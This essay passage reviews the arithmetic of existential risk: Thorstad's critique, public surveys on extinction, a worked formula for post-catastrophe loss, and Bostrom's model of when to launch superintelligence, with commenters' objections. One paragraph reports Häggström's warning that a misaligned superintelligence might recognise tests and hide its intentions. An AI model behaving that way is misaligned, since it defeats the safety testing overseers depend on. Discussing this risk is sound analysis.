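Thorstad's challenge is harder for longtermists to dismiss, because he grants them the total view and expected value. Many of them believe that humanity faces a high risk of extinction, and he argues that this belief undermines their case. In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, each century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of all later centuries is

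v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

The future is worth only 4 centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of extinction falls by f × r. Getting through the century is worth v/r, which is the century itself plus everything expected after it. Multiplying the two gives

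f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether that risk is 20% or 2%, because a more dangerous world also has a shorter future to protect. Even removing all of it would add no more than the value of one century.

Thorstad treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, but his assumptions also show how continuing danger affects the comparison between extinction and a survivable disaster. The next table gives the long-run loss from the 90% catastrophe if recovery again takes 500 years and the risk of extinction stays the same throughout.

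| Risk of extinction per century | Expected future, in centuries | Long-run loss from the 90% catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None for a million years | 10,000 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.36 |

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, five centuries of recovery take up much of the time humanity can expect to have, so a catastrophe that kills 90% of people is more than a third as bad as extinction. If the risk is above about 32% per century, the first 90% of deaths are a greater loss than the last 10%, even on the total view.

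Reducing risk is worth more if later centuries are more valuable, but it is still worth far less when the risk is high than when it is low. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, *High risk, low reward* values a 10% cut in this century's risk at 4.5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20%, and 49,950 times when it is 0.2%.

In a companion paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) examines Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Bostrom assumed a future of a billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have a one in 100 million chance (a millionth of a percentage point) of lasting that long, the risk must be below about two in a million in every century. A reduction that sounds tiny therefore requires the world to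 become and remain extraordinarily safe, which people alive today can't arrange.

Thorstad also reworks an estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In one version of the original model, the programme saves a year of life for $18 to $50. If total extinction risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000, because people saved from a pandemic may soon die of something else. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life.

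### If the danger falls

The usual reply is that humanity is living through a time of perils, and that the danger will fall if we get through it. *High risk, low reward* compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It is worth doing a great deal to help the first survive, but almost nothing can be done for the second.

Suppose humanity's risk of extinction is 20% per century during the "time of perils" and 0.1% per century afterwards. If the perils last two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 16 centuries of human life. If they last twenty centuries, the same cut is worth 0.4 centuries. The case for preventing extinction therefore depends on the risk falling soon and very far.

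Thorstad considers three reasons to expect this and doubts them all:

- Humanity may become wiser. He finds this too vague to explain a very large drop in risk.
- Richer societies may spend more on safety. He replies that new technology is the main source of danger, and that countries tend to leave global safety for others to pay for.
- People may settle other planets. This would help against asteroids, but he doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against an AI that had taken over the Earth.

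Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the time of perils. This is a large gap, because many longtermists expect it to. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) criticises Thorstad's treatment of space but shares the suspicion that humanity will not survive in the long run without some "real game-changer".

Other critics argue that nobody needs to be confident that the danger will fall. According to *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Thorstad's conclusion holds only if there is almost no chance of bringing the risk close to zero. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever, and a 1% chance that it falls after two centuries to one in a million. Humanity has a 64% chance of surviving those two centuries, and could then expect about a million more centuries. That 1% chance adds 6,400 centuries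 to the expected future, compared with 4 from everything else.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* also argues that averaging different estimates of a constant extinction risk understates the expected length of humanity's future. An estimate of 0.1% a year gives an expected future of 1,000 years, and one ten times lower gives 10,000 years. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years, but the average of the two risks would give only about 1,800.

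These replies make the expected future long again, at least for anyone who accepts expected value even when a small chance of a vast future decides the result. But they don't fully restore the gap between extinction and a survivable catastrophe. Suppose a collapse adds five centuries to a time of perils that would otherwise last two. At a risk of 20% per century, the chance of getting through falls from 64% to 21%, so the collapse removes about two-thirds of the future's expected value. The loss would be smaller if survivors lacked dangerous technology for most of that time, as they well might.

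### What people say when asked

Schubert and colleagues put Parfit's question to the public, with a middle outcome that kills 80% of people. They also tried other versions to find out why people answered as they did. They recruited 1,251 British participants, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. The table gives the share who found extinction "uniquely bad", which the researchers define as ranking the outcomes as expected and then judging the step from 80% to 100% dead to be the bigger one.

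| Version of the question | British participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| People die, no prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The researchers chose zebras and sterilisation because they expected people to think less about immediate suffering in those cases. The results mostly fit that explanation, though the American result for sterilisation fell just short of statistical significance. Students gave similar answers. Without a prompt, 37% found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 77% in the utopian version.

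Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might find extinction uniquely bad if they reflected more carefully. Participants who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to hold this view. But the prompts all directed attention to the future, and participants were never asked to picture the famine or what the survivors would go through, which might have moved answers the other way. In the utopian version, participants were also told that humanity would fully recover, so those who found extinction uniquely bad in that case needn't judge a real war the same way.

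The researchers gave the question to 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. Without any prompt, 86% of those who ranked the outcomes as expected found extinction uniquely bad. This small group was only 14% women and had an average age of about 30, which fits Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the field is unrepresentative.

People's stated priorities also depend on how the question is asked. Coleman and colleagues found that 63% of Americans in one survey agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. When another group ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In a further study, a short course in expected value made no difference to how participants ranked extinction against other problems.

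Participants thought pain would make extinction worse, but on average they considered even a painless extinction bad. Few seem to hold the strictest suffering-focused view. The reasons they endorsed most strongly for considering extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die.

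## A worked comparison with extinction

On the total view, an analyst can combine the estimates of survival, recovery and later prospects into one figure for the long-run harm of a catastrophe. For a nuclear war that kills 90% of humanity, the calculation needs four inputs:

- e, the chance that the survivors die out;
- r, the chance that industry returns if they don't;
- a, the rebuilt civilisation's chance of getting through later dangers, divided by the chance humanity would have had without the war;
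- q, the value of the future if it does get through, divided by the value of the future that success would have brought without the war.

With extinction set at 1, the long-run loss is

L = 1 − (1 − e) × r × a × q

The product is the share of the future's expected value that remains after the war. The formula gives a future without industry a value of zero, which is slightly too low because people living at subsistence level may still have good lives. The formula and its inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of the four numbers.

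The Effective Altruism Forum essay *fruit picking as an existential risk* similarly measures catastrophes in "units of extinction". It separates the chance of recovery from the chance of flourishing afterwards, which it defines as spreading to other stars and lasting there. Its author found a fair amount of research on recovery and hardly any on flourishing afterwards.

### Choosing the inputs

One reading of Rodriguez's judgment would put e between 1% and 10%. An optimist might put it as low as 1 in 10,000. If 800 million survivors formed 800 independent groups of a million, each with a 98.9% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is about 1 in 10,000. But an optimist who uses that figure must also believe that the chance of a shock that kills every group is less than 1 in 10,000.

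For r, there are figures in Rodriguez's older study of recovery. She estimated how long survivors would take to regain industry, and then the chance that a natural disaster would wipe them out first. Her results fit a simple formula. If recovery takes T years on average and the annual chance of natural extinction is μ, then

r = 1 / (1 + μT)

If T is 30,000 years and μ is 1 in 870,000, r is 97%. A much faster recovery raises r to 99.99%. If μ is instead 1 in 14,000, about the highest rate compatible with how long *Homo sapiens* has survived, r is 93% if recovery takes 1,000 years and only 32% if it takes 30,000.

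The method assumes that survivors always rebuild eventually. Rodriguez now doubts the study, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for a very long time. MacAskill estimated the chance of rebuilding at 95% or more, or below 90% without easily accessible fossil fuels.

The value of a depends on how much harder the next attempt would be. In the earlier example where each new civilisation has half as much energy, a is 0.77 (68% divided by 88%). In the harshest example in *fruit picking as an existential risk*, where the next civilisation takes 16 times as long, a is only 0.16.

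The quantity with the least evidence is q, which has to cover the number of people as well as their values and governments. In the 2021 interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Rodriguez said that a population cut by 90% could recover in about 100 years at the record growth rate of the 1960s, or in about 240 years at a slower rate that she associated with farming societies. At the growth rates of the years 1000 to 1500, recovery would take about 2,200 years. Even that is short compared with a future of a million years, so the speed of regrowth hardly affects q. But if the population stayed 90% smaller forever, q would be about 0.1, and the long-run loss would be at least 0.9 even if everything else went well.

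### Three cases

The last column of this table is 1 divided by L. It shows how many times as likely as extinction the catastrophe must be for the two to have the same expected long-run loss.

| Case | e | r | a | q | Long-run loss | Times likelier than extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 99 |
| Middling | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Pessimistic | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 1.3 |

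If extinction has a 1% chance of happening this century, then in the middling case a 3.6% chance of the 90% catastrophe would be equally bad for the long-run future. None of the middling inputs looks alarming on its own, and the last three are losses of only a tenth each, but together the inputs remove more than a quarter of the future's expected value.

The catastrophe immediately kills 7.2 billion people in all three cases, compared with 8 billion in an extinction. These deaths barely affect L, so an analyst should report them separately. Otherwise the optimistic case looks a hundredth as bad as extinction, although it kills nine-tenths as many people. If the catastrophe were 99 times as likely as extinction, the expected long-run losses in the optimistic case would be equal, but the catastrophe would cause 89 times as many expected deaths among people now alive. For someone who counts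 only those deaths, the two risks matter equally if the catastrophe is 1.1 times as likely as extinction, whatever happens afterwards.

The immediate toll could also be higher than 7.2 billion. Rodriguez expected hundreds of millions more to die in the famine and fighting that followed.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the middling case and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Long-run loss at its optimistic value | Long-run loss at its pessimistic value |
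|---|---|---|
| e, survivors die out | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| r, industry returns | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| a, later dangers | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| q, value of the future | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The result depends most on the chance that industry returns and least on the chance that survivors die out, e. The pessimistic value of e is a thousand times its optimistic one, but the formula uses 1 − e, which falls only from 0.9999 to 0.9.

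This ranking depends on the ranges. A 10% cut in r, a or q has the same effect on the result, so the most important input is whichever is most uncertain in proportion to its size. If a were 0.16, as in the harshest resource example, the middling loss would rise from 0.28 to 0.87. Someone who takes that example seriously has more reason to worry about a than about r. Better estimates of whether the survivors would die out, the question Rodriguez studied in most detail, would change the result much less.

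### Losses below 0 and above 1

If the war made survivors more careful with dangerous technology, *a* could be greater than 1. Raising it to 1.1 in the middling case lowers the loss from 0.28 to 0.12. This effect is limited because a civilisation's chance of getting through later dangers can't exceed 100%. If humanity's chance without the war is 85%, *a* can't exceed 1.18, and the middling loss can't fall below about 0.06.

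If humanity's chance without the war is only 50%, a could be as high as 2, which would make the loss −0.60. A negative loss means the catastrophe improves humanity's long-run prospects, even though it kills 7.2 billion people. In the middling case, that result requires believing both that humanity's prospects are already poor and that mass death would make people much wiser. Beckstead found little evidence for the second belief.

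A negative q means that the future after the war is worse than no future at all, for instance because a cruel regime rules forever. If q is −0.5 and the other inputs are middling, the long-run loss is 1.40, so the catastrophe is worse than extinction and would have the same expected long-run loss if it were 71% as likely as extinction. Regaining industry also makes the expected outcome worse. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.99 increases the loss from 1.22 to 1.44, because the survivors are more likely to end up in a future that is worse than none.

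Because q is an average, it can hide this danger. If there is a 90% chance that the future will be as good as the one humanity lost, and a 10% chance that it will be as bad as that one would have been good, q is 0.8, which looks like a mild decline.

The scale does not work if the future would have been bad on balance even without the war. Extinction would then prevent more harm than good, and setting its loss at 1 would make no sense. A commenter on *fruit picking as an existential risk* raised this problem, noting that people might spread wild animal suffering to other planets. The author agreed that the loss from extinction would be negative in that case, but doubted that people with so much control over their surroundings would create anything like wild animals.

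### How the calculation goes wrong

Multiplying the inputs is correct if they all describe the same war and each takes the earlier steps as given. The result can be far off if they are averages over different kinds of war. In the pessimistic case, r averages 0.5 and both a and q average 0.7. Suppose that half of these wars leave good conditions, with r at 0.9 and a and q at 1, and half leave terrible ones, with r at 0.1 and a and q at 0.4. The averages are unchanged, but the true long-run loss is 0.59 instead of 0.78, because the good conditions occur together.

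The error can also go the other way. Survivors who rebuild quickly may regain their weapons before they restore treaties. If r is 0.9 when a is 0.4, and 0.1 when a is 1, with q at 0.7 throughout, the loss is 0.86. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a similar warning about its framework, which treats prevention and recovery as separate factors. The same institutions and infrastructure may support both, so whatever weakens one may weaken the other.

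An analyst can easily count the same harm twice because the boundaries between the inputs are arbitrary. Rodriguez's estimates of r already include the chance that a natural disaster kills everyone during a long recovery. For a 30,000-year recovery at the higher rate of natural extinction, r is 0.32 because there is a 68% chance of dying out first. An analyst who also included that 68% in e would multiply 0.32 by 0.32 and conclude that only a tenth of the future's value remained, when the correct share is nearly a third.

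A similar mistake is possible with the 2022 tournament's forecasts. Its extinction figures cover every route to extinction by 2100, including a war whose survivors die out before then. Anyone who compares those figures with the chance of a catastrophe that leaves people alive in 2100 should count only extinctions after 2100 in e.

The probability and the loss it is multiplied by must also describe the same catastrophe. The superforecasters gave about an 8% chance to a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity but leaves survivors, and 1% to extinction. The middling loss of 0.28 was for a war that kills 90% of people, and most of the catastrophes in the forecast would be much smaller. Applying 0.28 to all of them gives an expected loss of 2.2% of the future, more than twice that from extinction. If a fifth of them were that severe and the rest had an average long-run loss of 0.02,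 the expected loss would be 0.57%, little more than half that from extinction.

*Fruit picking as an existential risk* has a version of this problem. Part of its estimate of the annual risk of collapse comes from a forecast of pandemics that kill at least 10% of people, and its author concedes that such pandemics may be too mild to bring down civilisation. Shulman and Thornley's threshold of 5 billion deaths is closer to a 90% catastrophe, but it still includes events that leave 3 billion people alive.

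Even a correct estimate of the long-run loss doesn't show where the next dollar would do the most good. Suppose the 90% catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening and would destroy 28% of the future's value, while extinction has a 3% chance and would destroy all of it. Extinction is then the bigger problem, with an expected loss of 3% compared with 1.4%. But suppose another $100 million would cut the risk of the catastrophe by a fiftieth, because few people have worked on it, and the risk of extinction by only three-thousandths. Spending the money on the catastrophe would save 0.028% of the future's value, about three times the 0.009% it would save if spent on extinction. Alexandrie and Eden's long-term value ratio is one attempt to rank causes by what a donor's money achieves instead of by the size of the loss.

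*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) makes this kind of comparison between AI safety and resilient foods, which need little or no sunlight (mushrooms, for example). It uses a Monte Carlo model, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. With some inputs based on a survey of risk researchers, the model gave about 84% confidence that the 100 millionth dollar spent on resilient foods would do more long-term good than money spent on AI safety. This result concerns the value of that dollar, so AI could still be the greater threat to humanity's future.

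## Deciding when to accept the risks of a new technology

British industrialisation is a well-documented precedent for adopting technology that brings great benefits and great harm. It made later generations far richer and healthier, but many people who lived through it gained little.

### Who paid for industrialisation

In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by another 90% and real wages by 123%. Most people who started work in 1790 would have died before wages began to grow faster.

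Other records make the first period look worse. Adult height depends partly on food and illness in childhood, and British soldiers born around 1850 were shorter on average than those born a generation earlier. Some economists think the decline partly reflects who enlisted, since healthy men may have found better jobs elsewhere. The death rates are harder to dispute. Life expectancy at birth in England stayed at about 40 from the 1820s to the 1860s, and around 1840 it was only in the mid-twenties in Manchester and Liverpool. These figures leave out the enslaved people in the American South who grew cotton for the mills.

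On the total view, the gains to everyone born since are enormous next to these losses. But that doesn't show the losses were worth accepting, because the gains may not have required them. Clean water and shorter factory hours later saved many lives without stopping industrial growth, and towns could have had both sooner. It is also hard to know how people would have fared without industry. Wages might have fallen, since England's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840.

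Most of the people who were harmed didn't live to enjoy the benefits, so someone with a person-affecting view in 1780 would have given little weight to the living standards of 1900. Bostrom's case for superintelligence is different because he expects the technology to stop people from ageing, so those who took the risk would receive the main benefit.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. If people have a constant chance m of dying each year, they can expect to live another 1/m years. Let m0 be yearly mortality without superintelligence and m1 yearly mortality after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Without a launch, a person can expect q0/m0 years, adjusted for quality. With a launch that has a probability x of killing everyone, the figure is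 (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching is therefore better for people alive now if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

He puts remaining life without superintelligence at 40 years, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. After a successful launch, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the quality of life stays the same, launching raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a 96% chance, average life expectancy would still rise from 40 years to 56.

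The threshold is lower if the benefits are smaller, as these figures from the paper show.

| Remaining life after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

When a reader complained that 1,400 seemed arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily". He wanted to answer people who claim that even a moderate risk from AI must shorten our lives.

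### When the catastrophe leaves survivors

In this model, a failed launch kills everyone. As an illustration, suppose it instead kills half of humanity, and the survivors go on living as they would have without superintelligence. The average person can then expect 1,400 years if the launch succeeds and 20 years if it fails (half of 40). Launching is better if

(1 − x) × 1,400 + x × 20 > 40

which gives a threshold of about 98.6%. Sparing 4 billion people raises the acceptable risk by only one and a half percentage points. Mass death weighs very little in this calculation because a successful launch multiplies everyone's remaining life by 35.

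A footnote in Bostrom's paper allows x to be read instead as the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. One reader drew the uncomfortable conclusion that the simple model would then favour a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the survivors 1,400 years each. Out of 8 billion people, 7.76 billion would die, and the remaining 240 million would have 336 billion years of life between them. Without the launch, all 8 billion together would have 320 billion. The model favours this launch for the same reason that it favours one with a 97% chance of killing everyone.

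The reader added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the certain death of 97% of people to a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have descendants. Yet nearly everyone would find the first option monstrous. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thought there might be moral reasons to distinguish deliberately killing a random part of the population from letting technology advance, and noted that the killing would leave people with radically unequal lives.

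That is a reasonable defence of the model, but it concedes that an average of years lived can't settle the question.

### How long to wait

In practice, people could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's next model assumes that the risk starts at p0 and falls at a continuous rate r, so that after t years it is

p(t) = p0 × e^(−rt)

Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but about 2.5% of the people alive now die before it happens. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

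p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

If the risk is already below the target, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. The target doesn't depend on the starting risk, so someone who repeats the calculation a year later gets the same launch date.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Delay if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
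| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the best delay is longest when safety research is fairly slow but still useful. A short wait is enough if research is fast, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves so little that the best choice is to accept a 69% chance that everyone dies.

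The paper then adds three refinements. The first is a time discount of 3% a year. The second is that life after a successful launch may be twice as good as life now. The third is that people may value their thousandth extra year less than their tenth, as do most people who would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The next table adds these refinements one at a time, for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The delays are Bostrom's, and the first column of figures follows from his formulas.

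| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% annual discount | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Also, life is twice as good afterwards | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Also, extra years have diminishing value | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting cuts the 97% figure by more than half. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only 33 present years and one of 40 years is worth 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice what people already have. Discounting also makes the choice of 1,400 years matter little in the later models, since a life expectancy of a billion years would be worth 33 present years too.

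Discounting can also make the best launch date earlier. If life afterwards were ten times as good, the best delay would be about nine years without discounting and four years with it, because an impatient person would want the improvement sooner.

These are averages, and people's interests differ a great deal. With no discounting and the same starting risk, someone who expects to live 10 more years would do best to launch after four months, at a risk of 48%. Someone who expects 60 more years would do best to wait nearly 13 years, until the risk is 13%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait.

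Whether to launch sooner or later depends on who counts as badly off. If a full life is about seventy years and any further years are a bonus, the young have the most to lose and the launch should come later. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because the frailty of old age may explain why extra years seem unattractive. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

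### Counting individual deaths or extinction

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, written five years earlier, asks the same question on behalf of humanity's survival. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.) If b is the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct from other causes, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* recommends launching when the risk falls to

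p* = b / (b + r)

This formula is almost the same as Bostrom's, but with extinction in place of individual deaths. If b is 0.1% a year and r is 10%, the tolerable risk is about 1%. Replacing b with the share of people who die each year, 2.5%, raises the tolerable risk to 20%. The two models therefore differ mainly in whether ordinary deaths count as a reason to hurry.

A government that cares mainly about its own country's survival might have a b of 1% and accept a risk of up to 9%. Better safety techniques could then backfire. If a new technique cut the risk of a launch from 15% to 7%, the government would go ahead, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

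Bostrom told his critics that a large nuclear war or engineered pandemic could be devastating for people alive now even if humanity recovered, so the chance of one in the meantime is a further reason not to delay superintelligence. Including this risk has a modest effect on his model. A 0.5% yearly chance of a disaster that kills half of humanity adds a quarter of a percentage point to yearly mortality. If superintelligence would remove that danger, the best delay in the 50% example falls from 9.4 years to 8.6.

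### Fast development and a late pause

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest after developers have built a sufficiently capable system but before they deploy it widely. They could then study the real system and use it in the research. In one of his scenarios, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first three to four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

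The first 1.3 years of a pause nearly halve the risk, while the next five years remove less than a quarter of what remains. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20% or 50%. A system with a starting risk of 50% would still have a 26% chance of killing everyone when it launched.

If such a system is five years away and safety research cuts the risk by only 5% a year until then, under the model it is better to get there faster so that the more productive research can start sooner. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on that later research making rapid progress at first, and the rates he uses for this progress are assumptions.

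Tests could show whether a longer pause is needed. In another version of the model, developers know only that the risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. One pass would lower the expected risk from 50% to 20%, and one failure would raise it to 80%. The best policy is then to launch early after good results and keep waiting after bad ones.

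This plan would fail if the system recognised that it was being tested and hid its intentions. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might do this, and he thinks current systems already show the beginnings of the awareness it would need.

Pausing late may also be harder or more dangerous than the model suggests. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead over its rivals, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself. But he estimates that the current leader is only a few months ahead, which might not be long enough for even the most productive part of the research.

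*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives another reason to prefer an early pause. In its model, a laboratory's existing system remains dangerous during a pause, and computing power keeps growing, so the laboratory catches up quickly afterwards. A 12-month pause at the start of the scenario adds 0.028 to the total exposure to danger during the pause and removes 0.201 later. A pause that starts about 13 months in has no net effect, and a later one increases the total. Bostrom's late pause does better only if researchers learn enough from the finished system to offset this disadvantage.

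Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. Governments might exempt military projects, or build a surveillance system to enforce the pause and then keep it. Work might move to less careful countries. Unused computing power might pile up and produce a sudden leap when the pause ended, or a temporary halt might become permanent. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where he posted the paper, objected that most of these are harms of a failed pause. A well-enforced pause would cover hardware and military work, and would end when people agreed it was safe to continue. The objection is fair, but governments have to choose among the pauses they can enforce.

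### Whether the benefits would arrive

The 1,400-year figure is far above what most experts expect from AI this century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a June and July 2026 survey of its expert panel.

| Median expert forecast | Recent figure | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
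| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

Saving over a million lives a year from three diseases would be a great achievement, but it would prevent less than 2% of the 62 million deaths that now occur each year. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would make much difference in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep death rates from these diseases high. Others thought AI might reduce that poverty.

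In the simple model, suppose that rapid progress gives people 56 more years and slow progress gives them 46, the same gains as in the forecasts. The highest acceptable risk from choosing rapid progress is then 18% (1 − 46/56), or 7.5% with a 3% discount rate. In the panel's previous survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. The 8-percentage-point difference is close to the discounted threshold, although many of those catastrophes would leave survivors.

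Even this calculation overstates what people alive today would gain from rapid progress, since many of them will die before 2100. But superintelligence might do more than the AI in the rapid scenario. The forecasts don't refute Bostrom's assumption, but a reader who accepts them should tolerate far less risk than his 97%.

Quality of life may not improve much either. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about average life satisfaction worldwide, which was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025. The median forecasts for 2040 were mostly between 5.5 and 5.6, and the highest in any scenario was no more than 6.1. Some forecasters thought few people would share in the wealth from AI, or that many would lose their sense of purpose. The forecast gains are far too small to suggest a life twice as good, though satisfaction scores may miss real improvements because people get used to them.

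The benefits might also go to very few people. A commenter on Bostrom's paper imagined that only about 3,000 billionaires got 1,400 years of life, which would raise the world's average life expectancy by about four and a half hours. The threshold in the simple model would be 25% if 1% of people got the treatment and the rest gained nothing, and 77% if 10% got it.

Another commenter, who posts as cousin_it, thought the paper had left out the worst outcome. Whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and medicine that could keep people healthy for 1,400 years could also keep them suffering for that long. If such a life were as bad as the good outcome is good, a 1% risk of it would count about as much as a 2% risk of death. Someone pointed out in reply that the powerful would have no economic reason to keep people in servitude once machines did all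 the work. Cousin_it answered that people also enjoy dominating others.

Several commenters wanted the paper to give more weight to other ways of extending life, such as longevity medicine or freezing people's brains in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would be a reason to launch superintelligence later, but replied that longevity medicine had advanced slowly and hardly anyone had signed up for brain preservation. His paper models a world in which mortality drops before the launch to a level that gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. With a 3% discount rate, the best pauses get longer, but not dramatically. The paper doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, which a decision-maker would need to know.

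### Giving some weight to future generations

Häggström was struck that an author who had done so much to make people care about the far future had left it out of this calculation. One LessWrong commenter rebuilt the model to account for future generations, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for them. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, this assumption lengthens the best delay from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction falls from 19% to 6%.

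Every launch in the paper's basic table moved back by at least four years, and many by 10 to 20. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, every delay was at least 28 years. (The commenter also found a mistake in Bostrom's table. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the best delay is 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

These results seem more useful than the original ones, because almost everyone cares at least a little about what happens after they die. People who hold the total view would wait much longer still, as Bostrom himself argued in "Astronomical Waste".

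*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* challenges this use of the total view. It contrasts AI with a giant asteroid, which would kill everyone and also prevent any later civilisation, whereas an AI that killed everyone might go on to build a civilisation of its own. A utilitarian who wants to delay AI for the sake of the far future therefore needs a reason to expect less wellbeing in a civilisation of machines than in one of human descendants. There may well be such a reason, for example if the machines had no feelings. The argument also doesn't justify the deaths of 8 billion people.

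### Other preferences and consent

Jan Kulveit, another commenter, noted that besides years of healthy life, people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Others pointed out that many people don't want to live for centuries. Bostrom accepted that people have such preferences. He replied that while concern for children favours a later launch, concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He thought preferences about the world's survival belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk.

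Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was much harsher. He compared the paper's moral view to a sociopath's, and argued that earlier generations who followed it would have gambled humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that philosophers often work out what a single view implies. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared only about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about all possible future people. Habryka agreed that governments don't show equal concern, but said that this is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. Most people's views probably lie between equal concern for all possible future people and indifference to extinction, which is another reason to prefer the versions of the model that include a sacrifice for future generations.

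The comparison with surgery raises the question of consent, since a patient can refuse an operation but a superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who object. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. He calls the paper's omission of this issue "shockingly elitist". He also fears that politicians and AI companies will treat the calculations as advice, while Bostrom can say he was only exploring one moral view.

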